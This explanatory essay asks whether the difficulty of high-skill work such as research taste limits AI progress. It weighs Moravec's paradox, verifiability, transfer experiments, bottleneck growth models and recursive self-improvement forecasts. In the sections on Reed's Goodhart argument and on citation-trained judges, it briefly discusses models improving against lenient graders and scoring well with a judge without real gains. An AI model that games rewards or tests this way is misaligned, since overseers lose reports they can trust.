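# Whether the difficulty of very high-skill tasks slows AI progress

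## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing text or solving a mathematical problem. The core of such a system is a model, a program that developers train rather than write rule by rule. They run it on examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The best systems have become more capable each year, and experts disagree about what happens next. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress by 2030 could follow any course from a plateau to rapid acceleration.

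One argument for the slower end of that range is that work that is hard for people to learn may also be hard for AI systems. Some work, especially scientific research, takes people years of training, and most people would never do it well. Such difficulty might slow AI progress, or keep it from speeding up as some forecasters expect. These are different outcomes, and difficulty could lead to either in more than one way.

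### Terms

A high-skill task is work that few people do well even after years of training, such as original research in mathematics, science or AI. This definition concerns difficulty for people, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, notes that this is at best a weak guide to difficulty for AI systems. The skill a task requires is also separate from how long it takes. A clerk may spend months checking invoices without any rare ability, while a mathematician who sees in an afternoon why a colleague's proof cannot work draws on twenty years of preparation.

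Bengio and colleagues define a capability in their glossary as something that a person or system can do, and how well they can do it under specific conditions. Capability progress is the rate at which the best AI systems become able to do more tasks, or harder ones. It excludes adoption, so if a hospital takes four years to approve a diagnostic program, patients benefit late but capability progress has not slowed.

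An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a computer, to finish a task. For example, an agent asked to find out why a program crashes might read the files, run some tests, edit the code and run the tests again. The term has no widely accepted definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The paper builds on earlier work that treats being an agent as a matter of degree along five components, including autonomy and coherence over time. Two claims about what "agents" can do may therefore concern quite different set-ups.

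A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring AI systems on them. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known answers, or broken programs for the system to repair. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare a new model's score with an old one's. They can also combine a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number, called an index.

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems better. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, divides this work between the two jobs that drive research at most leading AI companies. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments to keep them from crashing, and build datasets. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected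 results and decide which ideas get computing power. High-skill tasks are most concentrated in the scientists' work, much of which depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

AI R&D automation, then, means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI systems. Published definitions differ slightly, and the difference matters here. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, count any use of AI to carry out parts of the work, which leaves open whether the whole goes faster. Their version suits the present question better, because people disagree precisely about whether automation speeds up the whole. (They also include research on safety and security in AI R&D, where Toner and colleagues restrict the term to work that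 improves capabilities.)

### Three routes from difficulty to pace

Difficulty may matter simply because the high-skill ability arrives late. Suppose AI systems keep getting better at writing code and answering exam questions but cannot do original research for another fifteen years. Anything that depends on AI doing original research, such as a new theorem that no person would have found, would also be fifteen years away. This argument does not depend on how AI companies do their own work, but it does assume that gains in other abilities do not carry over to the high-skill one.

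A different argument concerns a feedback loop, often called recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Toner and colleagues quote I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who in 1964 predicted an "intelligence explosion" once someone had built a machine smarter than people. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives the modern version. Some researchers argue that once AI systems can do every task in AI R&D, they will build more capable systems, which will do the research better still. But AI research is a high-skill task. If AI systems cannot do it, the loop does not start, and human researchers continue to set the pace of progress.

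*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, presents an argument of this type from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI. Reed argues that AI research requires many skills, such as research taste and experiment design, that each take real-world experience to learn, so AI systems need data about how research goes before they can master it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* responds to worries about data in general by arguing that AI systems that are superb at AI research could invent learning methods that need far fewer examples. That may solve the shortage of data about other jobs, but it doesn't alone answer Reed's point that AI systems need data to become superb at AI research in the first place.

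AI systems might instead do most of the research but leave some hard tasks to people. Those tasks then become a bottleneck, limiting the pace of the whole process as the other steps get faster. Toner and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, which they name after Amdahl's law from computer science, AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but progress is limited by how quickly people can think up whole new research programmes. In the second, which they call the expanding pie, people keep discovering that further progress takes a new type of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so new human tasks appear as AI takes over the old ones. How much the remaining human tasks slow progress depends on how far plentiful AI work can substitute for scarce human work, which economists express in growth equations.

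People outside a company may find it hard to tell whether AI progress is limited because the feedback loop never started or because the remaining tasks are very hard. The difference is visible inside the company, where AI does little of the important research in the first case, while in the second it does nearly all of it and progress is still moderate.

A third outcome resembles both but has a different cause. In what Toner and colleagues call a fizzle, AI systems take over more and more of the research, but capabilities still level off early because each round of work yields too little to drive the next. This could happen even if no task were too hard for AI, so it would be wrong to blame a fizzle on the difficulty of high-skill work.

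### Two meanings of "slows"

Progress can be slower than the present trend, or slower than a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development. Suppose an index of AI capability has risen by 15 points a year, and a forecaster expects self-improvement to raise that to 30. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, progress is slower than the forecast but matches the trend. If the rise falls to 10 points a year, progress is slower than both. A system 60 points above today's best would arrive in two years at 30 points a year, four years at 15 and six years at 10.

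The rise could also settle at 20 points a year, so that the 60 points take three years. Progress would then be faster than the trend, but the forecaster could still correctly say that something had slowed it.

Writers use "slow" to mean either slower than the recent trend or slower than progress would otherwise have been, usually without saying which. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. There, "slows" means that gains are smaller than in recent years. The full title of Forethought's article on data bottlenecks includes the words "but they will slow it down", where "it" is an intelligence explosion. In that case AI progress keeps accelerating, but less steeply than it might have. So someone could consistently accept the Forethought article's claim and reject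 the OECD's slowdown scenario.

The three routes from difficulty to pace also have different effects on the invented index. If the feedback loop never starts, the index keeps rising by about 15 points a year, other things equal, because human researchers carry on as before. With a hard remainder, it rises by between 15 and 30 points a year, because AI has taken over part of the work and speeds up research, but by less than if it had taken over all of it. The yearly gain could fall to 10 points if the high-skill ability arrived late and systems had already made most of the gains available on easier tasks, so that the remaining points came from tasks they could not do. But if the index contains hardly any high-skill tasks, it could keep rising by 15 points a year even if the ability to do original research never appeared.

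Anyone with data on progress can check for a slowdown relative to the trend, provided they say which years set the trend. Checking for a slowdown relative to a forecast also requires an estimate of how progress would have gone with the feedback loop running. Nobody can observe that, so the estimate has to be supported by argument.

Even a clear fall in the index would not show that difficulty was the cause. Shortages of data, chips or energy, or a drop in investment, could have the same effect, and Bengio and colleagues discuss all of these as factors that could slow progress. A steady index would be ambiguous too, because research may be getting harder while companies compensate by using more AI to do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is simply the next step needed to maintain the present pace, rather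 than a sign that progress will accelerate.

Alignment research is the work of finding out how to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. How well AI systems perform this high-skill task is a different question from how hard alignment is, and an answer to one does not settle the other.

### What each kind of evidence measures

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes two common ways to forecast AI. One is to extrapolate from what past systems could do and how fast that changed. The other is to reason from first principles, for instance from the resources the human brain uses and the training data that exists for a given kind of work. Mathematical models of research are an example of the second approach. Economists use them to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, such as AI taking over every research step except one, so the results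 can be no better than the assumptions. Historical cases supply some of the facts these models lack by showing what happened to the pace and volume of skilled work after machines took over part of it.

Benchmark trends measure how scores on fixed tasks change from one model to the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers had people and AI agents attempt 170 tasks, and recorded how long the successful people took and how often each agent succeeded. For each agent, they then fitted a logistic curve relating its chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and METR plots it against the model's release date.

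A time horizon measures how long tasks take, so it captures skill only to the extent that skilled work takes longer. An expert usually produces more in an hour than a junior does, and *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* gives this as one reason to measure the cost of human work as well as its length. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI R&D on a ladder, from engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and then ideation, to strategy and leadership at the top. Benchmarks can give early warning because AI systems become able to do a task before companies rely on them for it, but data about the top of the ladder may not arrive until shortly before full automation.

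Experiments with research agents come closer to the high-skill task itself. Experimenters give an agent an open research question, with no answer to look up, and assess its work. This measures the quality of the research the agent can produce with the set-up, computing power and amount of human help they allow.

AI companies' own records measure how much research work AI does. Chan and colleagues propose several such measures, including how researchers divide their time and what share of R&D spending goes to computing power. Unlike benchmarks, these measures describe real work. But they cover research inputs more than outputs, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cautions that faster inputs do not guarantee faster outputs. Most of the records are also private, and the companies choose what to publish.

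Surveys and interviews measure what people believe. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports interviews with eight researchers and engineers about their daily work and their views on automating it. People who do this work know details that no benchmark contains, including which parts of their week they could automate, but their beliefs about the coming years are still forecasts.

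The same observation can support either side. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI systems that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress may see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress may blame poor software tools and expect developers to improve them soon. Similarly, when AI takes over a larger share of research tasks, a sceptic can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and grade, and that the rest will be harder to automate.

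## Why a task that is hard for people may be easy or hard for AI

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which most people cannot do in their heads, but they took until the 2010s to match people at the easy task of picking out each cat in a photograph. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, uses this contrast to illustrate that how hard a task is for people is only weakly linked to how hard it is for AI. The years of training people need to do research are therefore weak evidence about how well AI will do it. One explanation of what makes a task hard for AI is based on human evolution and implies that AI may master research fairly early. A rival explanation, based on the feedback a model gets in training, implies that parts of research will lag.

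### Moravec's paradox

The contrast is named after Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who encountered it in the 1970s while trying to make computers see. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) reviewed what programs could do at the time. A chess program had won the 1977 Minnesota Open against strong amateurs, and a system called Mathlab did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those subjects. Programs did worst at what people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning.

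His explanation at the time was that computers were too slow for tasks for which people have special wiring. He estimated that the human visual system carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, took at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it at least 1.6 million times too slow (10,000 × 160). Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*, wrote that in the 1960s, computers more powerful than those that had done well at chess and calculus could, with luck, find a block on a table and grab it. A later robot, the Stanford Cart, computed for about 15 minutes before each one-metre step and took about five hours to cross a large room.

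In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quotes this passage, the best-known version of the paradox. By 1988 Moravec had an evolutionary explanation. People perceive and move superbly and without effort because these abilities rest on a billion years of evolution. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are still bad at it, which makes it seem harder than it is.

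If that is right, research might be easier for AI than folding laundry. Narayanan doubts it, arguing that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, and AI researchers discuss only the ones that interest them. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that seem hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks that are hard for people will be easy for AI, even if that isn't true of tasks in general. He also points to vision, once a standard example of the paradox, where performance improved sharply around 2012 after researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips. That improvement is evidence against a permanent barrier, though it fits Moravec's older explanation about computing speed fairly well.

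### Epoch AI's two criteria

Erdil, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, reconstructed the evolutionary explanation from estimates about the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome holds only hundreds of megabytes, so genes cannot specify the connections one by one. They can specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest.

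Erdil then compares this learning with the training of an AI model. The brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, and a person has lived for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds by age 30, which makes 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The best AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation, and far more data. Erdil attributes performance to computation, data and algorithms, so if a person still does better at a task, the brain must have a better algorithm for it.

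Natural selection could have produced such algorithms only for skills that are old and made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is also old, but Erdil thinks selection for it was weak until human culture took off, because an animal gains little from communicating well when others do it badly. The reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too recent for selection to have produced such algorithms for it.

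He concludes from this that, as computing power grows, AI should take over a task earlier if evolution has done little to optimise people for it, and if developers can train AI on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

Under the evolutionary criterion, the difficulty of high-skill tasks for people would be a reason to expect AI to master them sooner. People tend to call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of the typical one. Skills that selection has worked on for a long time look easy because nearly everyone is good at them. In mathematical research, by contrast, one person could easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil concludes that a wide gap between people with equal training is a sign that AI will master the task early, and high-skill tasks often have such gaps. He listed the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, among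 the work that AI would automate early.

Erdil calls this explanation speculative, and one step in it is close to circular. The explanation works only if long periods of natural selection make the brain's algorithms much better than they would otherwise be. He supports this partly by noting that AI systems do badly on some tasks, which is the pattern he set out to explain.

### Chess, proofs, plumbing and research directions

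Evolution did nothing to prepare people for chess, for example, and a program can play more games against itself than a person could play in a lifetime. The chess programs of the 1970s did not need data from self-play, because they used rules and search methods that people wrote by hand.

Proof-writing also looks like a task that AI will learn early. People began writing proofs recently in human history, they differ enormously in their ability to do it, and a model can read more proofs than any mathematician. Written proofs are scarce compared with computer code, but AI systems can generate their own practice material by writing formal proofs, in which a computer can check every step.

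By both criteria, plumbing should be automated late. Plumbers rely on sight, touch and balance in awkward spaces, and there is no large archive of what they feel with their hands while looking for a leak. Erdil expects the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be automated later than that of researchers. But AI may well be able to work out early on which valve has failed from a customer's description.

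The criteria don't clearly show whether choosing a research direction will be easy or hard for AI. Science is recent, which suggests early automation. But a scientist may make only a dozen major choices of direction in a career, the results take years to come in, and papers rarely mention the projects that scientists considered and dropped. A model can read far more papers than any scientist, so it might still have more data than a person gets, if reading about finished projects teaches the same skill as choosing among unstarted ones. Erdil sees the lack of good data as the only obstacle for research, and expects developers to overcome it by paying people to produce data and by generating artificial data. But he doesn't explain how to weigh a shortage of data against a task's recent origin.

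Narayanan also questions the evolutionary criterion. Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without that foundation. A biologist who suspects that a strange result came from a dirty flask is using common sense about physical objects as well as logic. If choosing a direction depends heavily on such knowledge, the skill is older than it looks.

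### Feedback as the limit

Narayanan suggests that the real limit on AI reasoning may be a lack of verifiers, or ways to check an answer. A program can play millions of games of chess and get the result of each immediately, but there is no way to get an immediate, accurate verdict on each of millions of legal arguments it writes.

Developers first train the best models to predict a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and each attempt gets a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward does not track the quality of the work, the model learns to do something other than good work.

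A verifiable task is one whose result can be checked cheaply and reliably, such as a formal proof or a program with tests. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, and human judges can make systematic errors on it. (For some alignment work, a real test could also be dangerous.) The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable it is. He lists five properties that help:

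- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them.

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy says that to practise a task, an AI system must be able to restart it, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each. Where it cannot practise, its skill must come from imitating people or generalising from other tasks. Karpathy adds that in the 1980s, when people wrote every program by hand, the best predictor of whether a task would be automated was whether someone could specify its steps. That would explain Moravec's observation without appealing to evolution, since programmers could write down the rules of chess but not the steps by which they recognised a cup.

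On this account, chess and formal proof are ideal tasks for AI. AI would again learn plumbing late, but for a different reason. Anyone can see whether a pipe still leaks, but each repair takes an hour, and nobody can reset a kitchen to practice the same repair ten thousand times. Choosing a research direction does badly on almost every property. Experts disagree about which directions are good, results take years, and a good idea can fail because of a careless experiment. Wei notes that many scientific hypotheses are harder to verify than to think of, such as the claim that a diet of bison and broccoli benefits people, which would take years to test.

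The evidence for verifier's law has a weakness that resembles Narayanan's complaint about Moravec's paradox. Wei argues that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are few such benchmarks for comparison. Being easy to check also doesn't make a task easy to solve. For thousands of known "NP-complete" problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody has a fast method that always finds one. Wei allows for this by limiting his claim to tasks that are possible to solve, but that limit makes the claim harder to test.

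### Reed's argument about automated research

If AI systems nevertheless learn to do AI research, much of which consists of code and measurable experiments, they might invent training methods that also work for fuzzy tasks. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Reed argues that they would not do so quickly. This argument assumes that AI systems can learn AI research, whereas his argument about data in the previous section was about whether they could.

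He first claims that AI systems get good at what they practise. He thinks they do not have a single general intelligence that improves every skill together, which is why a model can pass a bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. AI companies have no record of people doing most kinds of work. They have commentary and advice, like someone trying to learn chess from articles without seeing a game. Coding is his main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

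Forethought argued that AI researchers could address data shortages by inventing methods that learn from far fewer examples. Reed answers that for most tasks the relevant data does not exist, so more efficient learning would not help. He thinks simulation would not supply the data either, because researchers in a data centre, human or AI, could not tell whether a simulated negotiation resembled a real one. Some of the information, such as what customers will buy, also does not exist until real people make their choices. He raises a similar objection to methods that would let AI learn on the job, because their designers would need to compare them on a wide range of real problems.

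The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed argues that if AI systems improved themselves against tests, their scores would rise fast while their ability outside the laboratory rose much less. He supports this with SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts. This shows that the grader is too lenient, but not that real quality stays flat as scores rise, which his conclusion requires.

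If Reed is right, other high-skill abilities would arrive only as fast as companies put AI to work in each field and collected the results, even if the feedback loop ran at full speed. Benchmarks with automatic scoring would not show this limit. Reed calls part of the argument a guess, and most of it depends on the belief that skills do not transfer well between tasks.

### Evidence on transfer

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. Those trained with reinforcement learning generalised much better to other tasks than those trained to imitate worked answers, which often got worse at them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved even when the reinforcement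 learning used other subjects. But subjects that were rare in that text were hard to improve this way, and scores on the harder benchmarks rose little or not at all.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, directly tested transfer between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each with the same algorithm, but varied the prompts and the source of the reward. One copy practised competition mathematics, and a program checked its final answers. Another practised open-ended conversation, and a reward model (a second AI model trained on human preferences) scored its answers. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and the share of comparisons won on two tests of open-ended conversation, which another AI model judged.

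| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Skill transferred only partly from verifiable to open-ended tasks. On AlpacaEval 2, training on mathematics gave the model 45% of the gain from direct training, and on Arena-Hard it gave 71%. A model trained on 46 times as many verifiable questions, from many subjects, scored about the same on conversation as the one trained on mathematics. Training on conversation, however, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

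This counts against a strict version of the verifiability account, because a reward model can stand in for a checker. But the main experiments used a model with only four billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and an untrained model of that size is so bad at conversation that almost any practice may help. It is also unclear where the preferences for a reward model of research programmes would come from, since nobody can judge a research programme in a minute, as a person can judge a chat reply.

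### Learning taste from the record

Past research is one possible source of feedback. Its later reception is already known, so developers could train a model to predict it without waiting years for each answer. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this with citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. From 2.1 million papers, they built about 720,000 pairs matched by field and date, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose one paper. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the more-cited paper and 0 otherwise.

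Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on new pairs of papers from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model without this training, scored 81.6%. A model had to choose correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. On papers from 2025, later than any in its training data, the trained model scored 83.1%. The researchers then used the trained model as a judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model wrote several follow-up ideas for a paper, the judge compared each with the others, and an idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. After training, the second model's ideas beat those of the original model in most comparisons on potential impact.

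The results show that a model can learn something about which papers other scientists will take up, but it is less certain that this is research taste. Citations partly reflect fashion, and in one example the trained model reasoned about how popular a topic was and how citations build up over time. Abstracts also usually report a project's findings, which someone choosing a direction doesn't have yet. The pairs leave out projects that people abandoned or never began, so the model learns little about bad directions that nobody published. The second model learned to score well with a judge, which is the kind of progress Reed warns about. A better test would be to carry out the proposed research and see which ideas worked.

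Some people still think AI will learn taste after the other skills. Wenbo had expected taste to be hard for AI to learn because both data and a reliable reward were lacking, but gave up that view after Anthropic tried to measure taste in real research sessions (*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*).

### What each account predicts for research

On Erdil's account, the main divide is between abstract and physical work. AI should get good at theory, experimental design and eventually choosing research directions before robots can do delicate laboratory work. This account would be doubtful if robots became competent plumbers while AI systems still could not pick a promising research question, despite having plenty of good data about research decisions.

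The verifiability account predicts that, even within abstract work, AI will improve much faster at formal proofs and code whose speed a computer can measure than at choosing research questions. AI research includes both kinds of task. A researcher may learn within hours whether a small change to training reduces a model's errors, but may need years to learn whether a line of research was worthwhile. AI should therefore get good at small choices between experiments well before it can set a research agenda. If AI's judgement about agendas improved as fast as its coding, without special training in that judgement, the account would be wrong and skill would transfer better than Yin and colleagues found.

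People who think taste can be learned from records expect developers to be able to close AI's lag in it. If they are right, models trained on the outcomes of past research should choose better directions, and pursuing those directions should produce better results. More accurate citation predictions would not be enough to show this.

Reed predicts that after AI takes over AI research, coding and benchmark scores will rise quickly, while progress in a field such as drug development will depend on how much AI companies have worked in it. Rapid progress in a field that had made little use of AI would be evidence against this prediction. Slow progress would be harder to interpret, because AI companies have put so much effort into coding that other fields might lag even if they were no harder.

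## Models of how one hard step limits the pace of research

If AI learned to write code and run experiments years before it could choose a research direction, researchers would have very fast help with most of their work but no help choosing a direction. How much this would speed up research depends on how much the steps rely on one another and how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

### Amdahl's law

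Suppose a project takes a researcher ten weeks, and AI can do nine of those weeks' work. If AI does it ten times faster, that part takes 0.9 weeks and the whole project takes 1.9, which is about 5.3 times faster than before. Amdahl's law gives the general rule. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even with infinitely fast AI, the project would take the one remaining week, so the speed-up could never exceed 10. The cap rises only if AI takes over more of the work, reaching 100 when AI does 99% of it.

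The remaining time also includes any new work that AI creates for people. If the researcher has to spend a second week explaining tasks to the AI and checking its results, the cap falls from 10 to 5.

In this model, a hard step limits how much research speeds up, but doesn't slow it below its present pace, because the step takes no longer than before. Amdahl's law can therefore explain why progress is slower than a forecast, but not why it would fall below the trend.

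### When easy work can replace hard work

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice, one kind can sometimes replace another. A chemist who cannot tell which of 200 compounds is worth testing might have robots test them all. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) allows for this with a weak-link model, in which the scarcest kind of work matters most but other work can partly make up for the shortage.

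The model has three main quantities: the share of research tasks that machines can do (γ), how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks (θ, which is always negative). If *r*(*j*) is the output on task *j*, the rate of progress is proportional to

[∫ *r*(*j*)<sup>θ</sup> d*j*]<sup>1/θ</sup>

This is a kind of average that gives most weight to the lowest outputs. As θ becomes more negative, the average approaches the lowest output, and extra output on other tasks stops mattering.

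Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines in the way that yields the fastest progress. Let *C* be how many times more research work a dollar buys from machines than from people. Compared with machines that only match people on cost (*C* = 1), Jones's solution implies that

speed-up = [γ*C*<sup>−*a*</sup> + (1 − γ)]<sup>−1/*a*</sup>, where *a* = θ/(θ − 1)

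With infinitely strong bottlenecks, *a* is 1 and this formula becomes Amdahl's law, with γ in place of *p* and *C* in place of *s*. The table compares that case with a looser bottleneck (θ = −1) when machines can do 90% of the tasks.

| Work per dollar, machines relative to people | Speed-up, strict bottleneck | Speed-up, looser bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 27.7 |
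| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 60.6 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

In both columns, as machine work becomes almost free, the laboratory can spend nearly its whole budget on people for the remaining tenth of the tasks, so it can afford ten times as much human work on each. With the looser bottleneck, abundant machine work also partly makes up for the shortage of human work.

The two columns barely differ when machines are ten times as cost-effective as people, so we could not tell from speed-ups at that level which kind of bottleneck research has. People who agree about everything AI can do today could still disagree by a factor of ten about its eventual effect.

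Jones also finds that when AI gets better at tasks it already does, each 1% gain in machine productivity raises the pace of research by a percentage equal to the machines' share of research spending. If a laboratory spends 30% of its budget on machines, making those machines 10% more productive speeds up its research by about 3%. That share can never exceed γ, and it shrinks as machines improve, because their part of the work gets cheaper. Smarter AI therefore brings smaller and smaller gains until it can take over new tasks, which in cancer research might include tests on cells, animals and people.

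### Why holding the pace takes more effort each year

So far these calculations have left out that research can get harder as the easier discoveries run out. In AI, one measure of progress is software efficiency, *S*. When *S* triples, developers need only a third as much computing power to train an equally good model. A standard equation, adapted from a 1995 growth model by another economist, Charles Jones, is

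growth rate of *S* = *S*<sup>−β</sup> × research effort

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, constant effort yields constant growth. If β is 1, the same effort yields half as much growth each time *S* doubles.

Suppose β is 1 and *S*, which starts at 1, triples every year. Effort must also triple every year to sustain that pace. If effort stays flat, *S* reaches 2.1 after one year rather than 3, 3.2 after two years rather than 9, and 4.3 after three years rather than 27. If effort doubles every year, the growth of *S* gradually slows from tripling to doubling each year. So if companies add people and computing power more slowly than before, progress can fall below its present pace without AI getting any worse at research.

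These numbers are close to actual estimates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that algorithmic efficiency (their term for *S*), research staff and computing power for experiments each triple every year. Research has also become harder outside AI. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress can still speed up if enough additional people work in parallel and build on one another's results. The paper gives writing, printing and digital networks as examples of what makes this possible.

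Diminishing returns also change the effect of the hard tasks that remain. Suppose AI takes over 90% of AI research and multiplies effort by 10, while staff and computing power keep growing as before. *S* at first grows ten times as fast. But the company uses up the easier improvements sooner, so growth falls back to tripling each year. *S* ends up ten times higher than it would otherwise be, a lead of about 2.1 years at that pace.

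If staff and computing power had stopped growing, the same tenfold gain could make up for about 2.1 years of missing growth, and then progress would slow. In this model, the difficulty of a high-skill task contributes to that slowdown, because AI cannot do the last tenth of the work and so cannot keep raising effort once people stop raising it.

The *AI 2027* forecasters, who wrote a scenario of rapid AI progress, had used a model in which a lasting doubling of research speed permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) corrects this assumption, which they say they had not noticed. With β at 1, a lasting doubling of effort puts *S* only about eight months ahead.

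### A loop without people

If AI can do all of the research, effort no longer depends on hiring. Each doubling of *S* lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so effort is proportional to *S* and the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*<sup>1−β</sup>. Progress keeps speeding up if β is below 1 and slows down if β is above 1.

Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, which makes room for a second AI researcher. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, but physical limits would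 stop it at some point.

Forethought measures the strength of the loop by *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. In the equation above, *r* equals 1/β, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimates for several fields, including central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. Its later analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives *r* a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, after the initial jump from automation.

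Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data behind such estimates are weak. Counts of papers leave out ideas from other fields, and counts of a company's own staff and computing power leave out what it learns from outside. If outside research contributed a lot, the estimates are based on the wrong amount of effort for each improvement. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments because more analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to settle whether *r* is above 1.

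Progress could still be fast if *r* is below 1. Forethought calculates that if *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI software would become about 30 times better in just under a year, even though each doubling would take 35% longer than the last.

### The AI Futures model

The toy model counts AI researchers without asking how good they are. The AI Futures model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* introduced in December 2025, puts the quality of research decisions at the centre. It defines

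research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Taste here also includes learning from the results of experiments, and better taste means more progress from each experiment. Throughput depends on coding labour and computing power. When coding labour becomes very abundant, computing power limits throughput, and further improvements in coding matter less and less.

The model has three stages. AI first automates coding. It then improves at research taste until it matches the best human researcher, at which point it can do all of AI research. After that, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. The same formulas apply throughout, and the company's available computing power can keep growing.

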